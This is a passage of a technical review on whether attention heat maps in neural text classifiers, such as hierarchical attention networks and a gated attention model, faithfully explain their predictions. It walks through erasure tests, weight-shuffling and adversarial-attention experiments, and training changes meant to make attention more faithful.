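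The layers differ in how they rank words as well as in how flat their weights are, so Guo is right that they pick out different words. In the picture book review, "movie" ranks above "big" at layer 8 (1.00 against 0.96) and well below it at layer 15 (0.02 against 0.15). Even layer 8 isn't completely flat, since "the" gets only a tenth of the weight of a top word.

### Nearly closed gates in the middle layers

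The gate controls how much a layer's selection vector changes the network's representation of the review. Guo plotted the gate values for the whole test set and for the predictable plot review alone. In both plots, the middle layers' gates tended to be close to 0. Guo takes this to mean that the middle layers mostly pass on what they receive from below, while the layers at both ends bring in new information from the text.

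This sits awkwardly with the heat maps. The middle layers are the ones where the sentence is supposedly composed, yet they are also the ones that do the least to the representation. Take a gate of 0.05, a number chosen only for illustration. If the layer below passes up the number 0.20 and the new transformation would make it 0.80, the layer's output is

$$0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.20 = 0.23$$

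With the gate at its starting value of 0.73, the output would be 0.64. Four consecutive layers with gates of 0.05 would still preserve about 81% of the original number, since $0.95^4 \approx 0.81$.

How much this matters depends on the review. In the predictable plot review, 11 of the 13 words selected at layer 8 already have weights above 0.95 at layer 4, where the gates may have been more open. In the picture book review, "not so much" and "big screen" are selected in full only at layer 8, which hardly alters the representation.

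A nearly closed gate also weakens the training signal. A change in the layer's attention weights can affect the output through the transformation, but the gate multiplies that effect by 0.05. It can also change the gate itself, but the sigmoid is nearly flat there, with a slope of about 0.05 compared with 0.20 at the starting value. Errors in the layer's attention weights therefore have little effect on the output. Attention at layer 8 may be spread broadly partly because making it more selective would improve the output very little. This is speculation, and Guo reports no attention weights from earlier in training that could confirm it or rule it out.

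The argument is not conclusive, because a gate is a list of 200 numbers, and a few open ones could matter even if most are near 0. The next layer's transformation is also non-linear and could amplify a change from 0.20 to 0.23. One could measure how much the middle layers contribute by closing the gates of one layer at a time and checking the accuracy, as Srivastava and colleagues did with their highway networks.

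### What the AGT can still combine

A defender of Guo could grant most of this and reply that the attention weights were meant to choose words, not to compose them. The selection vector then goes into the transformation and also sets the gate. "Not" can therefore determine which of the 200 numbers a layer changes, even if the layer changes them only slightly, and later layers can combine the words that earlier layers chose.

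This is a good reply, and there is some mathematics behind it. Ilse and colleagues cite a theorem about functions whose result doesn't depend on the order of their inputs. Any such function can be computed by transforming each item separately, adding up the results, and transforming the sum. With flexible enough transformations, they argue, attention of this kind could model any order-blind rule. (The AGT takes averages instead of sums, so it can't distinguish a review from the same review written out twice, but that is a minor restriction.)

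The AGT could therefore learn that "terrible" counts for less when "not" is also present, which a rule that adds up fixed word scores cannot do. This is an interaction between words, and perhaps a limited sort of composition.

The AGT can't learn which word "not" modifies. "Not terrible, funny" and "terrible, not funny" contain the same words, so any softening of "terrible" in one applies equally in the other. A grammatical tree records how words are grouped, but the AGT's input lacks this information. This need not lower accuracy much, as the AGT's 50.5% is evidence that a network that ignores word order can still do fairly well on these reviews.

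The ablations partly support the defender. Accuracy falls by 1.5 points without the selection vectors above layer 3, so some of those vectors help. But the experiment removes twelve of them at once, including those in the last few layers, where the gates are open again. It therefore doesn't show that layer 8 helps, or any other particular layer whose heat map looks like a composed sentence.

*Is Attention Interpretation?* (Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez, 2022) bears on how much a heat map could reveal if the combining does happen in the transformations. It studies the same attention formula on artificial data where the important items are known. Each example was an unordered collection of 250 items, such as images of handwritten digits. In the simplest task, the right answer was "yes" if the collection contained at least one 3. In two harder tasks, the network had to combine two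 kinds of item. The answer was "yes" under the AND rule if the collection contained both 3s and 9s, and under the XOR rule if it contained one or the other but not both.

Haab and colleagues measured how well the attention weights separated important items from unimportant ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For each task and type of data, they trained the five most accurate network designs 100 times each. The weights were usually a reasonable guide, with averages mostly between 0.7 and 0.85, but some networks classified very well with attention weights that were close to useless. They called a design bad if at least a tenth of its trained networks scored below 0.65 on this scale. Across three types of data, 2 of 15 designs were bad on the simple task, compared with 10 of 15 on both the AND and XOR tasks.

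Attention weights were less reliable when the answer depended on a combination, which is the case that matters for composition. Even perfect weights would have left out the most important part, how the digits combine to determine the answer. Haab and colleagues count 3s and 9s as important under both rules. For a collection that contains both digits, the ideal heat map is therefore the same under AND and XOR, even though the correct answer is "yes" under AND and "no" under XOR.

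## Word and sentence attention in document classifiers, tested by erasure

The AGT uses the same list of word vectors at every layer. In the hierarchical attention network (HAN) of Yang and colleagues, the first attention layer works on the words within each sentence, and the second works on the sentences within the document. The HAN also has encoders, so a word's score can depend on its neighbours. Serrano and Smith's later erasure tests on networks of this kind give direct evidence of whether the heavily weighted items determine the output.

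### Two levels, set by the design

A separate program first splits each document into sentences. In Yang and colleagues' 2013 collection of reviews from the Yelp website, a typical document has about 152 words in 9 sentences. For each sentence, a recurrent encoder produces vectors $h_{it}$, and additive attention averages them into a sentence vector $s_i$. A second recurrent encoder then runs over the sentence vectors in both directions and gives each sentence a new vector $g_i$, which also reflects the sentences around it. A second attention step, with its own matrix and scoring vector, averages these into a single document vector $v$:

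$$s_i = \sum_t \alpha_{it}\, h_{it}, \qquad v = \sum_i \beta_i\, g_i$$

$\alpha_{it}$ is the weight of word $t$ within sentence $i$, and $\beta_i$ is the weight of sentence $i$ within the document. A linear output layer classifies the document from $v$.

A HAN's heat maps show words at the first level and sentences at the second because its designers built it that way. An untrained HAN would show the same two levels, since training determines only how much weight each word and sentence gets. The deeper level does cover longer stretches of text, but the network didn't learn this. The network also has no level between the word and the sentence at which a phrase could appear.

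One published example shows how much depends on the sentence splitter. Yang and colleagues note that the HAN gives little weight to "i don't even like scallops" in a favourable review, and they credit this to its use of context from other sentences. But in their heat map, full stops break the remark into "i do n't", "even", "like" and "scallops, and these were a-m-a-z-i-n-g". The first three count as separate sentences, and none is a complaint by itself, so the network could give them little weight without much context.

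The HAN's word weights can't use context from other sentences, because its first encoder processes each sentence in isolation. A given sentence therefore gets the same word weights in a positive review as in a negative one, and only its sentence weight can change. Remy, Tixier and Vazirgiannis (2019) call this isolation the HAN's major limitation in *Bidirectional Context-Aware Hierarchical Attention Network for Document Understanding*. Their version, which lets the sentence encoder use the sentences before and after, was more accurate than the HAN on all three of their datasets.

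Word weights add up to one within each sentence, so they aren't comparable between sentences. For their pictures, Yang and colleagues multiply each word's weight by the square root of its sentence's weight, which keeps the main words of unimportant sentences visible. If one sentence has a weight of 0.64 and another 0.04, a ratio of 16 to 1, taking the square root reduces the difference in shading to 4 to 1.

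### "Good" in good and bad reviews

Many of the heat maps look sensible. The HAN emphasises "delicious", "amazing" and "terrible" in restaurant reviews, and "zebra", "camouflage" and "predator" in a question about why zebras have stripes. Yang and colleagues also plotted the weights of "good" and "bad" across the whole Yelp 2013 test set. Both words had weights ranging from 0 to 1. The weights of "good" clustered at the low end in one-star reviews and rose with the rating, while those of "bad" followed the opposite trend. Yang and colleagues conclude that the network captures how a word's importance depends on context, since "good" in a one-star review may be part of "not good".

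The encoder makes this possible, but the weights could vary in the same way even if each word's score were fixed. If "good" always scored 2, "not" 3, and "the", "food" and "was" 0, "good" would have a weight of 0.71 in "the food was good" and 0.24 in "the food was not good", only because "not" takes a large share. Negations and strong complaints are presumably more common in one-star reviews, so fixed scores could produce at least part of the trend. Plotting the scores before softmax would distinguish the two explanations.

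Yang and colleagues also trained a version that gives equal weight to every word in a sentence and every sentence in a document, so its heat maps would be a single uniform shade. Its accuracy was only 0.6 to 1.6 points lower than the attention model's across six datasets (47.8% against 49.4% on IMDB film reviews, for example). It still beat a word-level convolutional network by 7 to 10 points on the Yelp and IMDB data.

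Researchers still interpret attention weights much as Yang and colleagues did. *Explainable AI for Comprehensive Risk Assessment for Financial Reports* (2025) computes sentence weights with the same formula and uses them to explain how a network classified a document. *Enhancing Hyperspace Analogue to Language (HAL) Representations via Attention-Based Pooling* (2026) examines a review that praises a film's cinematography and condemns its acting. The network correctly classified the review as negative, giving "brilliant" a weight of 0.296, "awful" 0.266 and "completely" 0.235. The paper takes this to confirm a "holistic, context-aware reading strategy".

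Yet the word with the highest weight, "brilliant", favours the class that the network did not predict. Because attention weights are never negative, they can't show which class a vector supports.

### How an erasure test works

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) had already studied neural networks by erasing input words, hidden units and parts of word vectors. They also trained a system by trial and error to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes a network's decision. Serrano and Smith erased items at the final attention layer. They zeroed an item's weight, rescaled the rest and reran only the output layer, so the encoder's vectors did not change. Without the rescaling, the weighted average would shrink towards zero, which never happens in training, and the output might change for that reason rather than because the item was missing.

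Serrano and Smith describe this as the lowest standard that attention might be expected to meet. The test measures only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors that the attention layer receives, not how those vectors relate to the original words.

In an invented example, a classifier labels a three-sentence restaurant review as favourable or unfavourable. Each sentence's "lean" is the favourable score minus the unfavourable score that the output layer would give that sentence's vector alone.

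| Sentence | Attention weight | Lean | Weight × lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The food came quickly | 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.10 |
| It was delicious | 0.3 | +2.0 | +0.60 |
| The music was too loud | 0.2 | −1.5 | −0.30 |

Because the output layer is linear, the lean of the whole review is the sum of the last column, +0.40, so the classifier labels it favourable. Erasing the first sentence, which has the highest weight, raises the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4. The lean rises to 0.6 × 2.0 − 0.4 × 1.5 = +0.60, and the label stays favourable. Erasing the second sentence instead, which has the second-highest weight, changes the lean to −0.29 and flips the decision.

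The general rule is simple. If a favourable review has lean $M$, and sentence $i$ has weight $\alpha_i$ and lean $m_i$, erasing that sentence changes the review's lean to

$$\frac{M - \alpha_i m_i}{1 - \alpha_i}$$

This is negative exactly when $\alpha_i m_i > M$. With five or ten classes, the same condition applies between the predicted class and each rival. Whether an erasure flips the decision therefore depends on the weight $\alpha_i$ multiplied by the lean $m_i$, but a heat map shows only the weight.

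### Erasing the top sentence

Serrano and Smith used four datasets. Three consist of reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp, and the task is to predict the rating. The fourth comes from Yahoo Answers, and the task is to assign a question and its answer to one of ten topics. They trained HANs and "flat" networks, which have a single attention layer over all the words of a document. They therefore erased sentences in the HANs and words in the flat networks.

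The HANs and the flat network were about equally accurate. With recurrent encoders, the HANs were ahead by 0.3 to 1.2 points on the reviews, and the flat network was ahead by 0.9 points on Yahoo Answers. So even a correct account of how a HAN weights sentences would not show that the task requires a separate sentence level.

For each test document, Serrano and Smith erased the item with the highest weight, and separately erased another item chosen at random. These are the results for HANs with recurrent encoders, as percentages of test documents:

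| Dataset | Only the top sentence flips the decision | Only the random sentence does | Both do | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

Erasing the top sentence, the one with the highest attention weight, left the decision unchanged in 86% to 91% of documents. That is a large share, especially for the Amazon reviews, which average just over four sentences. The weights were still informative, though. Cases where erasing the top sentence flipped the decision but erasing a random one did not were about three to nine times as common as the reverse.

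Serrano and Smith found a similar pattern in the class probabilities, which can shift without changing the decision. Erasing the top item nearly always changed the probabilities more than erasing the random one, and in most of the exceptions the two items had nearly equal weights. But even when the weights differed by as much as 0.4, the difference in effect was often close to zero.

Redundancy probably explains some of this. If three sentences in a question mention basketball, any one of them is enough to classify it as sport, so erasing one changes nothing. A test that removes one item at a time can therefore miss sentences that matter.

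### Erasing items until the decision changes

To deal with redundancy, Serrano and Smith erased items one after another until the decision flipped. A good ranking of importance should flip it with few erasures. They compared four orders: random, by attention weight, by gradient, and by the product of weight and gradient. The gradient here is the rate at which the predicted class's probability rises with an item's attention weight.

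In the restaurant example, the gradient ranks the sentences by their lean, so "It was delicious" comes first and one erasure is enough. The attention ranking starts with "The food came quickly" and needs two erasures.

The attention order usually beat the random order, but it often did much worse than the two orders that used gradients. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, documents whose decision flipped sooner under the gradient order outnumbered those whose decision flipped sooner under the attention order by at least 1.6 to 1. In ten of the 16, the gradient order needed fewer erasures than the attention order for more than half of the test documents. Ordering by the product of attention and gradient often did slightly better than ordering by gradient alone.

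The gradient's advantage came from documents that needed several erasures. In 14 of the 24 models (the 24 include eight with no encoder), erasing the item ranked first by gradient flipped the decision less often than erasing the item ranked first by attention. Erasing the item ranked first by the product flipped it more often than erasing attention's first item in all 24, as the rule $\alpha_i m_i > M$ would suggest.

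None of these orders necessarily finds the smallest possible set. Checking every subset would take far too long, since even 20 sentences have about a million subsets. The comparison is therefore conservative, because the attention order did not find smaller sets that a simple alternative found, and both may have missed even smaller ones.

Softmax typically gives a few items high weights and many items tiny ones, but Serrano and Smith often had to erase surprisingly many of the low-weight items too before the decision flipped. Under some combinations of model and ranking, at least half of the documents kept their predicted class until nearly every item was erased. Even an accurate explanation isn't much use to a human reader if it needs hundreds of words at once.

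### Why encoders weaken the ranking

A recurrent encoder can copy evidence from one word into the vectors of many others. After it processes "the dessert was delicious and cheap", the vectors for "and" and "cheap" may also contain information from "delicious". Erasing the vector at "delicious" then leaves most of the evidence in place. Serrano and Smith tested this explanation with convolutional encoders, which give each vector information from at most two neighbours on either side, and with networks that had no encoder.

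In the flat networks, decisions flipped much sooner with convolutional encoders than with recurrent ones, and sooner again with none. The HANs showed a weaker version of the same pattern, probably because a document has few sentences and two neighbours on either side cover much of it. The table shows how often erasing the top sentence flipped a HAN's decision, along with the network's accuracy:

| Encoder | Flips, IMDB | Flips, Yelp | Accuracy, IMDB | Accuracy, Yelp |
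|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 14.4% | 10.4% | 50.3% | 63.0% |
| Convolutional | 18.1% | 14.4% | 48.9% | 61.0% |
| None | 41.4% | 26.4% | 46.1% | 58.6% |

Decisions are easier to flip without an encoder, so more flips don't necessarily mean a better ranking. In the Amazon HANs, erasing a random sentence flipped 5% of decisions with a recurrent encoder and 20% with none. Comparing rankings is more informative, and attention improved there too, generally matching or beating the gradient order when there was no encoder. The flat Yahoo Answers networks are an exception to the rise in flips, since the rate for erasing the top word fell from 9.3% with a recurrent encoder to 6.5% with none. Serrano and Smith suggest that words like "basketball" identify a topic more clearly than words like "love" identify a rating.

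Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, offer a geometric explanation. When all the word vectors in a text point in similar directions, almost any set of attention weights produces a similar average. They measured the cosine of the angle between each word's encoded vector and the average vector of its text. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In networks with LSTM encoders, the average cosine ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across datasets. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank it was 0.68, compared with 0.25 for vectors pointing in random directions.

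Mohankumar and colleagues also found that punctuation got 34% of the attention in Amazon reviews, although it made up 10.5% of the text. This may be because a full stop's vector contains a summary of the words around it. Training the encoder to keep its vectors further apart reduced the cosine on the treebank from 0.68 to 0.20 and made attention a better guide to importance, but accuracy dropped from 81.8% to 80.0%.

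A different kind of erasure gives similar results. In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) deleted words from the input in order of attention weight and had the encoder process the shortened text from scratch. On average across five datasets and two attention formulas, they had to delete 56% of the words to flip a decision with an LSTM encoder, 59% with BERT (a pre-trained transformer), 45% with a convolutional encoder, and 41% with a multi-layer perceptron (a simple network with no recurrence).

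Gradient order required fewer deletions than attention order with every encoder. On the treebank's sentences, which average 20 words, attention order required about nine deletions and gradient order seven. Chrysostomou and Aletras then gave each word an additional score that didn't depend on its context. With the simplest version of this score, the share of words that had to be deleted for the LSTM fell from 44% to 21% in gradient order, but only from 56% to 48% in attention order. Adding context-free information evidently isn't enough to fix the attention ranking.

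These results are a problem for anyone who wants to find phrases in attention weights, because attention ranked items best in networks that had almost no means of building phrases. In a flat network with no encoder, each word has the same vector in every text, so it always favors the same class. "Not" can draw weight away from "terrible", but it can't change which class "terrible" favors. An encoder can combine "not" with "terrible", but it does so before the final attention layer averages the word vectors, and that layer's weights are then a worse guide to what mattered.

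Removing the encoder also lowered the HANs' accuracy, by 1.5 points on Yahoo Answers, 4.2 on IMDB, 4.4 on Yelp and 5.7 on Amazon. Liu, Greene and Dong (2022) met a similar trade-off in *A Novel Perspective to Look At Attention*, which replaces the sentence level with learned topics. Each attention head at the first level weights the words for one topic, and the second level weights the topics. On short news items in 26 categories, the classifier scored 69.7% with GloVe vectors and 75.7% with vectors from a pre-trained transformer, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the more accurate version is harder to interpret.

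### What the erasure tests leave out

Serrano and Smith tested only the final attention layer. In a HAN this is the sentence layer, so they never erased the word weights that make up most of a HAN heat map. Their tests on flat networks give evidence about word weights, but in a different design. The tests also did not cover networks like the AGT, where many attention layers feed into one another. Serrano and Smith suggest that lower attention layers in a large model might work differently.

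They also left out the multi-head self-attention of transformers. Chrysostomou and Aletras included BERT, but they tested a separate attention layer that they added on top and left BERT's own heads for future work.

Nearly all the tests define importance by whether the predicted class changes. An item may therefore count as unimportant even if erasing it lowers the network's confidence from 95% to 55%. A heavily weighted item that supports a losing class also counts as unimportant, although it may have come close to changing the result. "Brilliant" in the film review could be an example.

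None of these experiments tested phrases. A researcher could do so by erasing two neighbouring words separately and then together, and comparing the results for constituents such as "very good" with those for non-constituents such as "not very". Doing this at the final attention layer would reveal little, because the linear output layer just adds up the items' weighted contributions. Any interaction between the words would have to come from the encoder, so the researcher would need to change the input text and run the encoder again.

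## Replacing a classifier's attention weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, replaced the attention weights but kept every item, unlike an erasure test, which removes items from the attention layer. If very different weights give the same prediction, it's hard to say that the network made the prediction because of the words that originally had high weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation and on where the replacement weights come from.

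Jain and Wallace's main example is a film review that includes the words "what a waste of time". A classifier with a recurrent encoder gave it a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the heat map emphasised "waste". Jain and Wallace then searched for other weights, without changing the encoder's vectors, and found a set that emphasised "was" but still gave an output of 0.01. Shuffling the original weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so neither heat map should be presented as the reason for it.

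### Agreement with other measures of importance

Before replacing any weights, Jain and Wallace checked whether attention ranks words in the same order as two other measures of importance. One is the gradient, which is how fast the output changes with a small change in a word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. The other is leave-one-out, the change in output when the word is deleted.

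They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.4 means that two rankings agree on 70% of word pairs. These are the averages for four datasets, with one figure for each of the two classes:

| Dataset | Recurrent encoder, gradient | Recurrent encoder, leave-one-out | Averaged word vectors, gradient |
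|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Anemia (hospital records) | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.42, 0.44 | 0.81, 0.81 |

The last column is for a network that transforms each word's vector separately and then takes the attention-weighted average, so no word's vector contains information about its neighbours. Some of its better agreement is built in. Let $z$ be the classifier's score before it becomes a probability, $\theta$ the output layer's weights, $x_t$ the input at word $t$ and $h_t$ the vector that attention averages. With the attention weights $\alpha$ fixed, the gradients are

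$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_t} = \alpha_t\,\theta^\top\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t} \quad\text{(separate words)}, \qquad \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_t} = \sum_j \alpha_j\,\theta^\top\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_t} \quad\text{(recurrent encoder)}$$

In the simple network, a word's own attention weight multiplies its whole gradient. With a recurrent encoder, the word also affects the output through every other word's vector, each of which has its own weight. The low correlations are therefore expected if the encoder spreads each word's information across the text.

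Wiegreffe and Pinter found these correlation results convincing. Mohankumar and colleagues were more critical of the statistic, Kendall's τ. It counts disagreements about the order of a long text's many unimportant words as much as disagreements about the top few. They used Pearson correlation, which depends more on the large values, and got 0.71 between attention and gradients on the treebank and 0.72 on 20 Newsgroups, where Jain and Wallace had found about 0.1.

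Jain and Wallace had anticipated the objection that noise from unimportant words lowers the agreement. Such noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, but those two measures agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by 0.2 or more on average. Still, readers of a heat map mostly look at the darkest words, and for those the agreement may be much better than a τ of 0.1 suggests.

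### Shuffling the weights

Jain and Wallace next shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts the change was small even though one word had a large weight. But shuffling often changed the output a lot for hospital records that the classifier labelled as showing diabetes. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in those records are near-certain signs of the diagnosis.

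Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that some of the datasets don't require attention. They trained the same network with all its attention weights fixed to be equal, and compared F1 scores for the positive class. On 20 Newsgroups the score was 0.934 with equal weights and 0.942 with learned ones. On AG News, a set of news articles, it was 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned ones. They dropped both datasets as unsuitable for the debate. They kept the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, where the scores were 0.822 and 0.831, but called it borderline. This is a problem for both sides, because 20 Newsgroups had the lowest correlations in the table above, and the treebank is the dataset on which Guo claimed to see phrases forming.

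But a particular network can rely on learned attention even when the task can be solved without it. Tutek and Šnajder made the weights equal after training instead of before. On 20 Newsgroups, this lowered the F1 score by 9.8 points, and shuffling them lowered it by 14.1. On the treebank, the losses were 2.8 and 5.0 points. So these networks used their attention weights, though not very much on the treebank.

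Tutek and Šnajder also found a likely reason why "was" can stand in for "waste". They passed each word's encoded vector through the output layer by itself, as if it had all the attention. In an example from the treebank, most words gave nearly the same probability as the whole sentence. The encoder had evidently copied the information needed for the prediction into the vectors of neutral words, so it mattered little which of them got the most attention.

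In a preliminary experiment, they stacked more recurrent layers below the attention layer. The table shows how many points of F1 the networks lost when their weights were shuffled:

| Recurrent layers | Treebank | AG News | 20 Newsgroups | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 14.1 | 13.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

Tutek and Šnajder call these results far from conclusive, but the trend is the same on all four datasets. It counts against layer-by-layer interpretations, because a deeper encoder has more opportunity to combine words into phrases, yet the heat map above it is less related to the output.

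### Searching for a different heat map

A random shuffle might leave the important words with enough weight. Jain and Wallace therefore ran an optimiser on each text to find the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 when the two sets put all their weight on different words. For many texts the search came close to that maximum. Finding such different weights was only slightly harder when one word had most of the attention.

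Some of this success is simple arithmetic. In the restaurant review used earlier to illustrate erasure, three sentences had leans of +0.2, +2.0 and −1.5 and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for a total of +0.40. Weights of 0, 0.543 and 0.457 give the same total. The sentence that had the most attention now has none, yet the prediction is unchanged, although nothing is wrong with the network or its vectors.

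Replacement weights for a two-class linear output must add up to one and give the same total lean as the original weights. With $n$ words, these two equations leave $n-2$ weights free to vary, as long as none becomes negative. An average sentence in the treebank has 19 words, which leaves 17 free weights, and an average IMDB review has 179, which leaves 177. Wiegreffe and Pinter make the same point less formally, and say the search's success is unsurprising. Researchers have since proved that transformers can also solve bracket-matching tasks with very different attention patterns.

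Their main objection is that Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the network. A trained classifier computes its weights with one set of parameters for all texts, but Jain and Wallace searched for new weights for each text separately, so perhaps no version of the classifier would produce those weights. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that their replacement weights might be unlikely given the attention layer's parameters.

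Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a complete second network, the adversary, to imitate the first one's predictions while attending to different words. For each text, training minimised

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term is the difference between the predictions of the adversary ($a$) and the original network ($b$). The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures the difference between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much that difference counts.

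Such adversaries exist. On IMDB, one scored as well as the original with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.41. On the treebank, the divergence reached 0.51 with an F1 score of 0.823, and could go above 0.6 with little further loss in performance. Retraining the original network from different random starting points changed its treebank heat maps surprisingly little, so the adversary's maps differ by more than ordinary variation between training runs. On the other datasets, differences of this size were harder to achieve than Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had suggested.

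### Giving the weights to a simpler network

Wiegreffe and Pinter also asked whether the learned weights contain useful information. They trained a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours, and imposed attention weights on it from outside. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Treebank | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
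| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the recurrent classifier | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The recurrent classifier's weights helped more than those the simple network learned. This is good evidence that the recurrent classifier's weights aren't arbitrary, although the gain on the treebank is small. It is weaker evidence that the classifier relied on the words it weighted, because it computes the weights after processing the whole text. The weights could therefore hint at its prediction, for instance by favouring "good" in reviews it has already classified as positive.

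Wiegreffe and Pinter take the adversary's poor scores to show that its attention lacks something the original had learned. But the adversary is a different network with different vectors. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, suggest that such a network moves information from one word's vector to another's. If so, the adversary's weights could suit its own vectors and still be useless to a network that processes each word in isolation.

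### Two meanings of "explanation"

Jain and Wallace were looking for a faithful explanation, one that gives the model's actual reasons for its prediction. They think that if several explanations are equally good, the model should highlight all of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter answer that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that attention offers *an* explanation, and finding another doesn't make it false. They add that some researchers use "explanation" for any plausible reconstruction of a decision, and that explanations of this kind have to be tested on people, which Jain and Wallace did not do.

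The two sides disagree less about faithfulness than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that if a model can produce very different weights for the same prediction, attention alone doesn't reveal how its inputs led to its output. They write that their own adversarial models should make anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" cautious. Jain and Wallace say that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not the ground truth either.

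The word "an" also supports the defence less than it seems to. A review can contain two sufficient reasons for a verdict, such as "waste of time" and "terrible acting", and a heat map that shows only one of them is incomplete but not wrong. But "was" is not a reason for disliking a film. Its vector probably works as a substitute because it contains information from the rest of the review. If so, neither heat map shows where that information came from.

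### If "not so much" could disappear from the map

Neither pair of authors tested phrases, but their arguments apply to Guo's network, the AGT. At layer 8, its heat map for the "picture book" review highlights "not so much". Someone might find other weights for that layer that leave out "so" and "much" without changing the output.

This would refute the claim that the prediction depended on layer 8 selecting the phrase. The heat map would still contain a run of three words that form a reasonable constituent, but we would lose the reason for thinking that the run mattered to the prediction.

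The network might still have used "not so much". In a recurrent classifier, the vector at "movie" might already reflect the whole phrase, so the attention layer could skip all three words and still pass on their combined meaning. The heat map would not show that composition. This can't happen in the AGT, which has no encoder. However, its earlier layers do give "so" and "much" some weight, and because the gates in its middle layers are nearly closed, replacing the weights at layer 8 would probably change little.

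Wiegreffe and Pinter require the weights to come from a working model, which is especially strict for the AGT because each of its layers gives a word the same score in every review. A version that stopped selecting "so" in this review would have to lower the word's score in every other review too. Replacement weights might therefore exist for this one review even if no trained AGT could produce them.

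Failing to find a replacement wouldn't prove much about phrases either, because it would mean only that the output depends on the weight on some of these words, perhaps just "not". A better test would train two adversaries to break up selected runs of words, one for runs that are constituents and one for equally long runs that are not. If the network uses phrases as units, the first adversary should lose more accuracy.

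### Training for more faithful attention

Several researchers have tried to change the network so that its weights affect the output more. Mohankumar and colleagues did this by making the encoder's vectors less similar to one another. In one version, the encoder removes from each new vector the part that points in the same direction as the average of the earlier ones. In the other, training penalises similarity between vectors. After either change, shuffling the weights altered the output much more. On Yelp reviews, the penalty also reduced punctuation's share of attention from 29% to 3% and increased the share given to adjectives.

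On the treebank, the heat maps became more trustworthy, but the encoder lost its advantage over a network that processed every word in isolation (80.0% accuracy against 80.1%). That loss matters for anyone interested in composition. The encoder kept more of its advantage on other datasets. On Amazon reviews, its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.9%, still well above the 87.9% of the network without context.

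Tutek and Šnajder tried to keep each encoded vector close to its own word. One method penalises the distance between the encoder's vector and the original word vector. Another hides some words during training and has the network predict them as a side task. On the treebank, shuffling the attention weights lowered F1 by 5.0 points without the distance penalty and by 18.0 points with it. The penalty reduced F1 with unshuffled weights only from 84.2 to 83.5.

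A network that is sensitive to shuffling may still be bad at combining words. In one of their examples, a sentence about viewers who like "difficult" films, every version of the classifier predicted a negative review because of the word "difficult". A heat map that shaded that word would accurately show that the classifier had failed to combine it with the rest of the sentence.

The context-free word scores that Chrysostomou and Aletras added did not help attention identify the single most important word. With additive attention, deleting the top-ranked word flipped 7.3% of decisions, down from 8.4% without the scores. When words were ranked by the product of attention and gradient, the rate rose from 11.7% to 14.0%.

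Making the weights sparse, so that many are exactly zero, produces cleaner heat maps in which any selected phrase stands out. However, Meister and colleagues found that the correlation between attention and the importance of input words fell as they increased sparsity. They also measured how evenly the input words influence each encoded vector, on a scale where 1 means equal influence. With a recurrent encoder on the treebank, the average was 0.93 with ordinary attention and 0.91 with sparse attention, so even when sparse attention selects only a few vectors, those vectors still depend on many words.

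### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still cite both sides, but they increasingly test what attention heat maps suggest. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) repeats the argument that attention is "an" explanation, then checks it by removing the sentences with the most attention and seeing how the predictions change. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) treat attention maps as a source of hypotheses and argue that only interventions, such as removing a head, can show what drives a model's behaviour.

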